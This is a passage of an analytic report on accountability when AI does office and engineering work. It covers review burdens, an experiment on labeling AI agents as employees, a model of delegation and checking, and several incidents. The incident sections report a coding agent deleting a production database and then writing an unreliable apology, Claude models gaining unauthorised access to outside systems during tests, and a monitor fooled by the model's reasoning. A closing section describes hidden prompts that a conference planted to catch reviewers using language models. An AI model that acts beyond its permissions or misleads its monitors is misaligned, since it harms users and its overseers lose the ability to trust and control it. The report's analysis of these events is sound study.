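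Evidence about teams in general is mixed. Xu, Kharrufa and colleagues (2026) found that when teammates worked at different times, they typically used AI alone and brought the output to the group later, which left less room to negotiate. By contrast, HCL Review's *Grounded GenAI Rewires Work* (2026), a podcast summary, describes a randomised experiment with 316 employees in 42 teams. Employees given an AI system customised with the firm's own knowledge became more central to their colleagues' collaboration, and specialists became more sought after. The difference may come from the tool, since a system that draws on shared knowledge gives people a reason to talk to whoever supplied it. Still, being more sought after means answering more requests, so this is better evidence that AI can connect people than that it removes handoffs.

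AI seems to shift work to reviewers much more often than it causes the reasons for a decision to be lost. Company records or strongly one-sided survey answers show doubled review loads, larger changes and longer waits, while the results on missing intent are mixed. Still, AI does break up the work for some teams. About a quarter of the reviewers who responded to Newman and colleagues said that, at least half the time, an author they asked about a change couldn't explain it, so more hours would only partly help those reviewers.

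### Fixing work before it reaches a reviewer

Most of the popular remedies shift work back to the author. Respondents in the same survey marked the remedies they had used or seen, and picked the two that helped most. The last column is the second figure divided by the first, which is roughly the share of people with experience of a remedy who put it in their top two.

| Remedy | Used or seen it | Picked it as one of the two most helpful | Rough share of users |
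|---|---|---|---|
| Author reviews their own change first | 41% | 27% | 66% |
| Author gives more context on intent and decisions | 36% | 26% | 72% |
| Change must be ready before review (tests pass, no more edits) | 41% | 15% | 37% |
| Block changes above a certain size or complexity | 18% | 11% | 61% |
| Assign more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% | 35% |
| Management encourages or rewards review | 27% | 16% | 59% |

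These are ratings of helpfulness, and Newman and colleagues tested none of the remedies. A team that adopts self-review may also already have careful authors, in which case the effect of their care could be mistaken for an effect of self-review.

Self-review is the most obvious fix for Marta's change. If she had read all 400 lines, she might well have questioned the rule about missing records. But many teams now let the author use AI for this step, and 69% of respondents to the questions about AI tools had used or seen this. It works if the author reads the findings. If Marta passes them straight to the coding agent, she is still only relaying messages between programs. One engineering manager asks everyone to run his team's review agent before submitting anything, then runs the same check himself to see whether they did.

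A written statement of intent has a similar weakness, because an agent can produce one in seconds. In the survey, people who submitted better descriptions weren't able to explain more. It is harder to bluff an answer to a specific question, such as "What happens to an invoice with no delivery record?", and harder still to bluff in a conversation. Of the practitioners surveyed by Rahman and colleagues, 82% said a professional response to feedback would strongly influence whether they found a newcomer's AI-written change credible, compared with 23% for an active profile on the code-hosting site GitHub. Before reviewing anything, 56% would ask a newcomer to demonstrate understanding if they suspected that person had submitted AI output and meant to disappear.

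Readiness gates stop reviewers from wasting time on a change that doesn't run or that the author is still editing, but they wouldn't have caught the problem with the missing records. If the agent also wrote the tests, it would have written them to count a missing record as a delivery, and they would all pass. Some practitioners wanted evidence suited to the type of change, such as a rollback plan for a database migration. For Marta's change, it would be useful to require a list of last month's invoices that would have been paid under either the old rule or the new one, but not both.

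A size limit doesn't reduce the total amount of reading. If Marta has to divide 400 lines into seven parts, Tom gets seven requests instead of one, and he could lose track of how the parts fit together. The benefit is that Marta has to decide where to divide the code, which is difficult without understanding it, though she could ask the agent to divide it for her.

Paid review time is the most direct remedy when AI shifts effort to reviewers, though only about a third of the people who had seen it tried ranked it among the two most helpful remedies. The median respondent already spends six to ten hours a week on reviews. If a reviewer's eight hours doubled, reviewing would take two working days a week, and someone else would have to take over part of that reviewer's own work. Few firms seem to plan for this. One interviewee complained that leaders expect faster coding but that reviewing is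 "not factored into anything", and another felt pressure to merge three pull requests a week because of performance reviews. A firm that rewards merging but doesn't credit reviewing will get many pull requests and tire its reviewers, whatever its guidelines recommend.

With more time, Tom could have reread the seventh file and seen that the rule was still there despite his comment. But he would still have had to work out the reason for it himself, perhaps by asking finance which suppliers never have delivery records. He would then have been doing the part of the job that Marta skipped.

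Automated review has been measured more than any other remedy. It let the company in the study by He and colleagues keep merging code while its reviewers fell behind. The rate at which merged code was reversed stayed flat, which is mildly encouraging, but the company introduced automated review everywhere at about the same time, so the study has no comparison group.

A large firm could get better evidence fairly cheaply by choosing half its teams at random and requiring authors in those teams to review their own changes for three months, while the other teams continue as before. It would then compare the two groups on how long reviewers spend on each change, how many faults are found later, and how often an author can explain a randomly chosen line without opening the agent.

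## Whether people check AI work well enough to answer for it

Giving reviewers more time makes work more accountable only if they use that time to find mistakes. When Wiles and colleagues asked managers to review and sign off on five documents, the managers caught about 41% of the errors. A reviewer who misses more errors than they catch can still improve a document, but their signature is poor evidence that the document is correct.

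### Three labels on the same work

Wiles and colleagues recruited 1,261 managers, directors and executives in finance and human resources through a company that finds professionals for business research. According to Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, they came from the United States, Canada and the European Union. All worked in the private sector, had at least two years' experience and reviewed similar documents at least quarterly. About a week after a first survey, 857 returned for the experiment, and 813 of them passed an attention check.

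The finance managers received budget documents and the HR managers received job descriptions, all containing errors that the researchers had planted. They had 20 minutes for all five. Within each profession everybody saw the same documents, but a short introduction gave one of three accounts of where they came from:

- the manager had drafted them with an AI tool;
- ALEX-3, an "AI employee" who reported to the manager and appeared on the department's org chart, had drafted them;
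- Alex, a human employee in the same position, had drafted them.

The detailed figures here come from a preliminary draft of March 2026. HRD's account of the July version repeats the main ones.

The researchers scored each review with a measure called F1, which combines precision (the share of a manager's flags that were real errors) with recall (the share of the real errors that the manager flagged):

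F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the documents contain 17 errors, and a manager flags ten passages, seven of which contain errors. Precision is 70% (7 of 10), recall is 41% (7 of 17) and F1 is 0.52. Managers in the AI-tool group averaged roughly this precision and recall.

Across the whole sample, the labels made no statistically significant difference to any of the main outcomes. Managers told that Alex was a person caught no more errors on average than the others, although HRD's report suggests that they checked more carefully. So the low catch rate probably has little to do with AI. Four minutes is a short time to check a budget document, and the managers had never seen these budgets before.

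### Firms that already list AI agents as staff

In the first survey, 23% of the managers said their firm lists AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts. Among these managers, calling the AI an "AI employee" rather than an "AI tool" seemed to matter a good deal. The last column below is the average for the "AI tool" group plus the estimated effect of the "AI employee" label.

| Managers whose firms list AI agents | Told "AI tool" | Told "AI employee" |
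|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.44 | About 0.37 |
| Share of errors caught | 37% | About 30% |
| Asked for another reviewer when this could cost them | 50% | About 72% |
| Share of accountability they gave themselves | 51% | About 42% |
| Share of accountability they gave the AI system | 19% | About 27% |

Most accounts of the study quote the fall in F1 as a 16% drop in error detection. Requests for another reviewer rose 44%. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports an 18% drop in error detection without mentioning that it applies only to a subgroup. A reader could easily conclude that giving an AI agent a job title makes managers in general careless, which the full sample doesn't support.

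Asking for another reviewer was usually the right decision under the experiment's rules, although the researchers interpret the extra requests as managers avoiding the work. *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that study co-author Matthew Kropp called it "passing the buck" and said that it makes work for somebody else. A manager who requested another reviewer earned a small reward if they had caught fewer than half the errors, and lost the same amount if they had caught more. Most managers caught well under half. By this scoring, the "AI employee" label improved the subgroup's decisions about when to ask for help by about 17 percentage points.

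A second reviewer can also find many errors. If two people each catch 41% of the errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 65%. In practice, both would tend to miss the same difficult errors, so the real figure would be lower. It would fall further if the first reviewer read carelessly, knowing a colleague would also check.

### The accountability wedge

According to Krass, one manager told the researchers about an agent that their firm had named Kevin. When something goes wrong, people there ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" Wiles told HRD that people who find an error in a spreadsheet normally think they made it, but might start to blame the spreadsheet if everybody called it Steve.

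Wiles and colleagues call the result an accountability wedge, a gap between whom people hold responsible and whom an organisation can hold responsible. In the experiment, managers divided 100 points of accountability among themselves, their team, their leadership and the AI system. The number of points given to the AI system is a rough measure of this gap, because an organisation can't hold the system responsible. In the subgroup, that number rose from 19 to about 27 under the "AI employee" label. The managers still gave themselves the largest share, but they felt less responsible than their firm would expect of the person who signed.

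In the laptop case, the wedge would appear when the finance director asks the approving manager what happened. The manager may feel that Heath Ledger got the invoice wrong, but the finance director can only discuss it with the manager, who never expected to have to explain it. This is why Wiles and colleagues want every agent to have a named owner and important decisions to have minimum standards of review.

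*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* tested a seemingly opposite hypothesis, that people who work with an AI system blame themselves more when a loan decision goes badly. The two ideas can both be right, because that study compared an AI partner with a human colleague, who can share the blame, whereas the subgroup result compares two descriptions of an AI system. The org-chart experiment also found a slight difference in the direction the paper predicted. Managers gave themselves 59 points when they had used an AI tool and 56 when a human employee had drafted the documents, though a difference that small could be chance.

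### How far to trust the subgroup result

If managers from firms with listed agents were as common in the experiment as in the survey, there were about 190 of them, or a little over 60 for each label. That is a small sample for such a prominent finding. Wiles and colleagues registered their outcomes in advance, but they don't say that they registered this way of dividing the sample. When researchers find no effect overall but find one in a single group, there is a risk that they would have reported a different group if the results had been different.

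The statistical evidence is stronger than that suspicion would suggest, but it is uneven. If the label had no extra effect in firms with listed agents, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 250 tries for requests for review and about once in 30 for the F1 score. The result for the shift of blame passes only the weaker 10% test. The researchers also divided the sample by daily use of AI, by industry and by company size. That makes 16 comparisons across the four main outcomes, and about one should pass the usual 5% test by chance. Two did, both for firms with listed agents and both in the direction the researchers' theory implies.

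More seriously, the managers weren't randomly assigned to their firms. Firms that list AI agents on their org charts are larger, and their managers in the sample were less senior. The experiment can show that the label changed behaviour within this group, but it can't show that the org chart caused the reaction. Removing ALEX-3 from a firm's chart may therefore not make its managers check AI work any better.

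These managers were also more likely to say they review AI-generated content thoroughly (66%, against 59% of the other managers), but their scores under the "AI tool" label were, if anything, slightly lower. This is a reason to discount self-reports about checking, including those of the Microsoft reviewers who thought AI had improved their reviews.

The subgroup result is a plausible warning, and somebody should try to repeat the finding with several hundred managers from such firms. The 41% catch rate is more solid because it holds under all three labels, but managers might well do better when reviewing their own firm's budget with their job at stake.

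### Why a sensible worker may not check

Workers who check AI work poorly aren't necessarily careless. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who knows exactly how good she and the AI system are and has no bias towards machines, yet often decides not to check.

She makes two choices. She gives the task to the AI system with probability *d*, and if she does, she puts an effort *s*, between 0 and 1, into checking the result. If she finds an error, she redoes the task by hand. The chance that the task ends well is:

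p(d, s) = (1 − d)·p_w + d·p_a + d·(1 − p_a)·φ(s)·p_w

Here p_w is the worker's own chance of getting the task right, and p_a is the AI system's. The first term covers tasks she does herself, and the second covers tasks that the AI system gets right. The last covers those where the AI system fails, she notices (with probability φ(s)) and she then does the task correctly. In the paper's main example, the chance of noticing is:

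φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs)

The number α is her checking ability, and β is her execution efficiency, which determines how much effort she needs to do the task by hand.

Under Huang and colleagues' default values, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI system 65%. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the institution gains 14 and loses 12. The worker bears the full cost of her effort, and the institution bears 30% of it. Checking at full effort costs 1, using the AI system costs nothing, and doing the task by hand costs 5(1 − β).

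With an efficiency of 0.5, doing the task by hand takes 2.5 units of effort. Her payoff is then 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 2.5 = 2.0, and the institution's is 6.75. If she hands the task to the AI system and doesn't look at the result, her payoff rises to 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1, but the institution's falls to 4.90. She saves all her effort, while the institution bears most of the damage from the extra mistakes.

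The following table shows what the worker would choose at various levels of checking ability.

| Checking ability (α) | Checking effort she chooses | AI errors she catches | Tasks that end well | Value to her | Value to the institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work by hand, no AI | – | – | 75% | 2.00 | 6.75 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0% | 65% | 3.10 | 4.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 23% | 71% | 3.25 | 6.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 40% | 76% | 3.55 | 7.34 |
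| 1 | 0.68 | 58% | 80% | 4.03 | 8.48 |

A strong checker and the AI system together get more tasks right than either could alone, so human review can add a great deal. The weak checker in the second row would catch very few errors for the effort. For a worker with this efficiency, the first bit of effort brings a benefit of 5.6α per unit, minus 1 for the effort itself, so checking is worthwhile only if α is above about 0.18.

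Some workers check the AI's work and still leave the institution worse off than before it had AI. This happens whenever a worker's ability is between 0.18 and roughly 0.37. A log would show these workers opening the documents and sometimes correcting them, so a firm that only asked whether they were reviewing the work would be satisfied.

### Small differences and sudden changes

At an efficiency of 0.5, checking effort climbs quickly but continuously once ability passes 0.18. Sudden jumps occur among faster workers, for whom doing the task by hand is a serious alternative. For any given level of checking, the worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of tasks she delegates. She therefore delegates everything or nothing, and a tiny change in ability can reverse the choice.

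At an efficiency of 0.8, a worker whose checking ability is just below 0.352 does everything by hand. A worker just above that level delegates everything and puts three quarters of full effort into checking. Her success rate is 74% instead of 75%, and the value to the institution is 7.00 instead of 7.20. The institution does slightly worse with the better checker because she finds delegation attractive before she can check well enough to make it safe.

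That loss is small. The largest drop in this example comes from a very slight difference in speed between two weak checkers, whom their manager would probably see as nearly identical. The one with an efficiency just above 0.72 does the work by hand, which is worth 7.08 to the institution. The slower one delegates without checking, which is worth 4.90.

Huang and colleagues also tried a version in which delegation becomes gradually more burdensome for the worker as she delegates more. She then delegates only part of the work, and the sudden switch becomes a smooth transition. Real jobs may well be more like this, since most people hand over some kinds of task before others. The conflict of interest still remains. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) contains a similar result, in which workers delegate more than their organisation would like because delegation saves them effort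 and exposes the organisation to the errors.

### Better AI can mean less checking

In the model, buying a better AI system can leave the institution worse off. When the AI system is right 65% of the time, a fast worker (efficiency 0.8) who is a poor checker (ability 0.1) works by hand, and the institution gets 7.20. If the AI system improves to 70%, she switches to delegating without checking, and the institution gets 6.20.

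This trouble goes away as the AI system improves further. At an efficiency of 0.5, the institution does better with unchecked delegation than with work by hand once the AI system is right more than about 72% of the time. When the system is right 90% of the time, unchecked delegation is worth 11.4 to the institution, compared with 6.75 for work by hand. Many firms now use AI for tasks at which it is at least as reliable as their staff, so Huang and colleagues' default setting, where the person is more accurate than the AI, may describe a shrinking share of office work.

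With an AI system that is right 90% of the time, even the strong checker cuts her effort from 0.68 to 0.13 and catches 21% of its errors instead of 58%. This is sensible, because most of her checks would find nothing, and the firm gets far better results overall. But when one of the remaining errors causes harm, the person who approved it is less likely to have checked it properly. A named owner who must explain individual decisions may therefore find the job harder with a good AI system than with a mediocre one.

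All these values depend on numbers that Huang and colleagues chose to make the effects visible, so a firm can't use them to find its own thresholds. Huang and colleagues also assume that the worker's beliefs are accurate. When they let her overestimate the AI system, she delegated more and the losses spread to more kinds of worker.

### Over-reliance at work

Evidence from real tasks suggests that people may not check AI work well enough to answer for it, though most of this evidence is thin. Huang and colleagues cite studies in which people relied on AI more when tasks were harder, even where the AI was less accurate.

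Huang and colleagues also fitted their model to one clinician from a collection of chest X-ray readings. Working alone, the clinician matched a panel of experts on all 14 conditions in 17 of 38 cases. The AI system did so in 14. With the AI system's output, the clinician did so in 15, one more than the AI system but two fewer than when working alone, and took about a third less time per case. Differences of one or two cases could easily be luck, and they present the exercise as an illustration of how to fit the model.

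Some people pass on work that they know they haven't checked. Confluence (2026), a newsletter on AI and leadership, describes a survey by the software company Glean of 6,000 office workers in the United States, Britain and Australia. Of those who used AI, 69% admitted to passing on output that they couldn't stand behind. This figure is hard to interpret because it covers everything from work they believed was wrong to work they couldn't have explained if asked, which is much less serious. Glean also sells AI software meant to reduce this kind of trouble. The same workers reported spending 6.4 hours a week making AI output usable, which includes checking it, so they evidently do check, but many run out of time or patience before they finish.

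Pay can also weaken the incentive to check AI work. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment at Alibaba in August 2024, in which 302 customer service workers supervised an AI agent's chats while handling other chats themselves. For chats only people could handle, their pay depended on volume and quality. For chats the agent could take, it depended only on volume, whether the agent or the worker handled them. Unless the company penalized poor quality in some other way, workers earned as much from a supervised chat they ignored as from one they read closely. In Huang and colleagues' terms, the company had given them almost no stake in success.

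### Getting people to check better

Research cited by RAND suggests that holding people accountable helps, but in the model this has a limit. The weak checker, with an ability of 0.1, has 14 points at stake, 8 from success and 6 from failure. The firm would have to raise that total to more than 22 before she began to check at all, because the threat of blame has little effect on someone who expects to find nothing by checking.

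A firm could reward the checking itself, often called accountability for process. Huang and colleagues tried a bonus of 0.2 for each unit of checking effort. At an efficiency of 0.5, workers then start checking at an ability of about 0.14 instead of 0.18, so some more workers check, but the weak checker still doesn't. The firm also needs a way to observe effort. Counting how often a manager opens the delivery records is unreliable, because some managers will open them without reading them.

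The model's results support making people better at checking. If the weak checker's ability rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the value of her work to the institution rises from 4.90 to 7.34. Training is one way to do this, but better evidence would probably help the invoice manager more, since even an expert can't find ten missing laptops in a memo that leaves out the delivery. Putting the order, the invoice and the warehouse count on one screen would make a very difficult check easy.

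Time to check matters most for people who would use it well. If a deadline limits the strong checker's effort to 0.3, less than half of what she would choose, the value to the institution falls from 8.48 to 7.27. The deadline doesn't affect the weak checker, who wasn't checking anyway. Estimates of what AI saves may leave out the time spent checking. SmartBrief's *The AI management advantage will decide the next productivity race* notes that OpenAI's figures for how much faster its models complete some professional tasks exclude human oversight.

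The invoice firm could measure how well its managers check by planting errors, as the org-chart experiment did. Each month, IT might add 20 false invoices to the approval queue, each with a known fault, and block them from payment whatever the manager decides. Airport security software similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. If a manager catches 8 of the 20, the estimated catch rate is 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 20% and 60%. After five months and 100 planted invoices, the range narrows to roughly 30% to 50%.

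Planted errors would also let the firm measure the workload at which checking stops working, which nobody has measured for the responsibility vacuum. If a manager catches most of the planted errors at 50 invoices a day and hardly any at 200, the limit is somewhere in between. *Intelligent AI Delegation* calls it crucial to establish how many AI agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. Planting errors may also make people more alert, because they know there is something to find. The org-chart experiment can't show whether this happens, because it had no group with clean documents.

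The way a screen presents the AI system's answer also affects the person checking it. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, warns that a score can anchor a reviewer's judgement and that a confident but unsupported reason can look authoritative. It proposes comparing four arrangements:

1. a person working alone;
2. a person who sees the AI system's prediction without reasons;
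3. a person who sees the prediction with reasons linked to the evidence;
4. a system that passes uncertain cases to a person or asks for more information.

The review recommends measuring how long people take, how often they correct the AI system and how serious the remaining errors are. People working alone are an important part of the comparison. Without them, a firm could see its managers correct 40% of the agent's mistakes and conclude that review works, when the same managers might have made fewer mistakes doing the task themselves.

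Another possibility is to have people form their own judgement instead of checking a finished one. The review describes a randomised study by Jabarian and Henkel in which an AI voice system conducted job interviews, while human recruiters evaluated the candidates and decided whom to hire. The recruiters had no AI verdict to approve, so they had to reach their own. For invoices, the manager could enter the number of items that arrived before seeing what Heath Ledger recommends. That would take longer than signing, but a manager who had to type "30" next to an invoice for forty laptops would probably notice the mismatch.

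## Whether responsibility can be traced after something goes wrong

Suppose no manager had to type "30", and the firm paid for all forty laptops. Six months later an internal auditor finds that ten are missing and wants to know who should explain the payment and what needs to change. The approving manager has since signed thousands of other invoices and remembers nothing about this one, so the auditor depends on what the firm recorded at the time.

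### What an investigator needs

| Record | What it could establish about the laptops | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Heath Ledger, in a particular version, handled the invoice, and not a clerk whose login it was using | Why the firm trusted that version |
| Delegated authority | The agent could recommend a payment but not make one, and a named person had set this limit | Whether that person understood what they were allowing |
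| Inputs | The agent had the invoice and the order, but no delivery record | What staff knew and never entered, such as the warehouse email |
| Actions | It matched forty laptops to forty and recommended payment | Whether a careful clerk would have done the same |
| Approvals | The manager signed at 4:12 pm | Whether the manager checked or understood anything |
| Reasons | The memo gave the match as the reason to pay | Whether that reason really produced the recommendation |

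Software can automatically record identity, authority, inputs and actions. In the laptop case, these records would give the auditor most of the information needed to trace responsibility. The list of inputs contains no delivery record, so the auditor would ask IT why it is missing.

The approval entry is much weaker evidence, for the same reason as in code review. Adding how long the manager had the memo open can show that they didn't check it, but not that they did. Four seconds is too short to check the memo, but a manager who had it open for four minutes may have been on the phone.

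Authority is also hard to record, because the access somebody meant to give an agent may differ from the access it had. In December 2025 an outage hit Cost Explorer, a tool from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. A senior Amazon employee told the *Financial Times* that in two recent outages engineers had let an AI agent resolve an issue without intervening. Amazon replied, according to The Stack, that an engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected, and called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue." Both descriptions could fit the same event. An agent working through an engineer's role can do whatever that role allows, and the log may not record which of them acted.

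### Amazon's outages

A larger dispute followed in March 2026, when Amazon's retail website failed several times in about a week. Amazon agrees that the outages happened and that managers discussed them at a meeting on 10 March, but it disagrees with the press about AI's role.

The *Financial Times* saw a briefing note for the Amazon meeting that described a "trend of incidents" and mentioned "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to Ars Technica's 2026 report *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*. The note also listed new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that the newspaper saw two versions of the note, and that somebody had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. According to *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg,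 2026), the newspaper also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off their AI-assisted changes.

Amazon denied most of this. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that it had introduced no new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributed the outage to user error, which its systems had allowed to do more damage than they should have.

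The two accounts of the approval rules may be compatible. NDTV, summarising a *Business Insider* report on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 critical systems, in which two people had to review each change. That rule applies to every change, made with or without AI, so Amazon could adopt it and still truthfully deny having made a rule about AI. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* presents extra senior reviews of AI-assisted changes as fact, which is more than the evidence supports.

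Amazon's statement that the cause was "unrelated to AI" is hard to reconcile with its own description. If the engineer would not have made the mistake without the tool's advice, then that advice was one of the causes. The engineer's decision to follow it, the failure to update the wiki, and whatever let a single error spread so far were also causes. Amazon may mean that AI wasn't the main cause, but that is a judgement about what people should have expected of the engineer, which no one could settle from a log.

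Labeling each code change as human or AI would presumably not have revealed the AI tool's part in this outage, because this change would correctly have been labeled human. To find the tool's part, an investigator would need the engineer's question, the tool's answer and the wiki page as it stood that day.

AI may not have been involved in the worst outage. The internal documents reportedly attribute 120,000 lost orders to an outage on 2 March, in which Amazon's AI assistant Q played some part, and 6.3 million to another on 5 March. The second outage reportedly followed a change deployed without the formal documentation and approval process. If so, Amazon had the poorest records for the outage that lost the most orders.

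### The deleted database at PocketOS

What happened at PocketOS in April is much less disputed. A coding agent used a valid access token to delete the company's database at its host, Railway. Crane says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took nine seconds. Four organisations each controlled something that could have prevented or reduced the loss.

| Party | What it controlled | What is disputed or uncertain |
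|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, the user | Where it kept the token, what the agent could reach, and whether it had a recent copy of its data elsewhere | Crane says Railway gave no warning that a token for managing web domains could also delete data |
| Cursor, the tool maker | The agent's standing instructions and any checks on its commands | Crane says Cursor's advertised guardrails failed, but that is one side's account |
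| Anthropic, the model developer | How its model tends to behave when it meets an obstacle | How much of the decision came from the model and how much from Cursor's set-up |
| Railway, the host | What each token allowed, how quickly deletions took effect, and how it kept backups | Crane says Railway offered no narrower tokens, while Railway says it did but didn't make the choice obvious |

Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and concedes that customers who deleted a storage volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind, while a program that sent the same request directly got an immediate deletion. Railway has since added the delay to direct requests. It also recovered the data within days, although when Crane wrote his post he had only a three-month-old copy and feared the rest was gone.

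Railway was probably in the best position to prevent lasting harm, because a delay protects customers from mistakes by agents and engineers, and from thieves. PocketOS could also have protected itself by keeping a recent copy of its data with another company.

Railway could tell from the token which account the request came from, but not who or what had sent it. Its system handled the request as it would have handled one from an engineer or a scheduled script. If PocketOS had given the agent its own token, limited to the staging environment, the log would have shown that the request came from the agent, and the deletion would have failed.

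Afterwards Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It wrote a long apology, which he calls a confession, saying that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had violated every principle it was given. This is poor evidence of what caused the deletion, because the model wrote it after the event, and Anthropic found in tests of its own models that the phrasing of a follow-up question influenced the reply. One of the rules the agent quoted against itself prohibited destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code. Deleting a storage volume isn't a git command, so the rule, read literally, didn't cover it. An investigator who believed the confession would conclude that the agent disobeyed a clear rule, and might never fix the rule's wording.

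### The test incidents at Anthropic

Investigators rarely have as much evidence as Anthropic had about its own models, because it had recorded their written reasoning as well as their actions. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they could reach the internet because of what Anthropic described as a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the test environments.

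Anthropic initially considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, saying the models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. In September it changed its mind, added a fourth incident, and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own account of them.

Its researchers tested the explanation on the most worrying case, which involved Claude Mythos 5. They showed separate copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, and the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so only about 1% of the time. When the researchers replayed parts of the session with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model acknowledged the possibility more often but was about as likely to carry on. It dropped its original plan only when they told it outright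 that it was on the public internet.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* still blames the environment for giving the model false information that it believed. That explanation was reasonable in July, but the experiments make it hard to accept for Mythos 5. The open connection can't explain every case either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate British government test in which the same model took unauthorised actions online after the testers deliberately gave it internet access.

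Tracing responsibility through an agent's recorded reasons can fail, because those reasons can mislead a reviewer who would have judged correctly from the actions alone. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems over the Mythos 5 session, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, apparently because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. When the researchers removed the written reasoning and left the actions, the monitor flagged about half of them.

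Each company contributed to the incidents. Irregular provided an environment with an open connection, and in one test it chose a fictional target that shared its name with a real website. Anthropic wrote instructions that set no limits on where the models could search. It also ran the models without their usual safeguards, which is normal for such tests, and generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

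The models' behaviour was another cause, and Anthropic has to answer for that too. The company traced some of this behaviour to its choice between two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which had been trained with exercises meant to teach it to respect limits. Employees found the version without the exercises much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company now calls removing the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour. This is good tracing because it identifies a decision that people made and can change.

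Nearly all of this account comes from Anthropic. Irregular told Axios in July that its own investigation was continuing (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). Anthropic said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", in keeping with a "blameless postmortem", a review that looks for causes without punishing anyone. This approach makes it easier for staff to admit mistakes, but outsiders don't learn from it whose job it was to check the connection.

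In a letter to Anthropic, US congressman Greg Casar (2026) asked whether anyone had collected the network logs and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. He also objected that no outsider could evaluate Anthropic's assurances while it withheld the logs. Later in September, Anthropic published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident and agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, see transcripts and question employees. The interviews could matter as much as the transcripts, which record what the models did but not whether each company assumed the other had checked the connection.

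Anthropic had records of the fourth incident but didn't find it promptly. The incident took place in January, and Anthropic missed it in a July search of about 141,000 transcripts. Staff found it in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic has since asked outside evaluators who test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to confirm before every test that the environment is sealed, to state what is off limits, and to monitor the model as it works. If something similar happens again, an investigator will at least know who was responsible for these checks.

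### When nobody can separate the contributions

In each of these cases, an investigator can distinguish what the software did from what people did. This is often much harder in office work, where someone may develop an idea over an hour of conversation with an AI system.

In *Nobody Did This*, Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues (2026) use the term "contribution dissolution" for work in which AI has blurred who contributed what, what was original and who is accountable. They argue that information about who contributed what may never have existed, because a person who thinks a problem through with an AI system may not know which ideas were theirs, even at the time. The paper cites research by Zindulka and colleagues in which people often forgot whether they or the AI had produced something, most of all when the work mixed human and AI steps.

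Suppose the finance supervisor uses a chatbot to help set the limit for automatic payments. She suggests $3,000. The chatbot brings up fraud, so she tries $1,500. It points out that this would send managers another 600 invoices a month, and after a few more messages they settle on $2,000. Even with a full transcript, the firm might not be able to tell whose idea the limit was.

Imteyaz and colleagues planned a workshop exercise to make the same point. Participants would receive a finished report, its drafts and a log of every exchange with AI agents. They would then try to work out who had the central idea, whose view prevailed in a disagreement, which contributions survived the agents' rewriting, and who should be accountable if the main claim proved wrong. The organisers did not expect participants to find definitive answers in the log. Because the organisers planned to write the materials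 themselves, the exercise could illustrate their argument but not test it.

The question of accountability seems easier than the other three. If the firm gave the supervisor the job of setting the limit, she answers for it, whoever thought of $2,000. Contribution dissolution makes it hard to credit people and to reconstruct how they reached a decision, but it threatens accountability mainly when the person in charge can't give their own reasons for the result.

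### Hidden prompts at a conference

Many institutions have responded to AI use by asking people to disclose it or by trying to detect it. One of the larger attempts at detection was at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where researchers review one another's papers.

As Ye describes it, ICML's policy had two tracks. A strict track prohibited reviewers from using language models. A more permissive one let them use a model to help them understand a paper or polish their wording, but limited how much of the critical assessment or writing they could delegate. ICML later reported that it had used hidden prompts to identify possible violations of the strict policy. It then rejected hundreds of submissions in connection with reviews that appeared to break the rule.

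The episode suggests that a ban can be enforced, and there are reasons to enforce it. Authors need to trust that reviewers follow the rules, and a reviewer who breaks an explicit ban has done something wrong even if the review is excellent.

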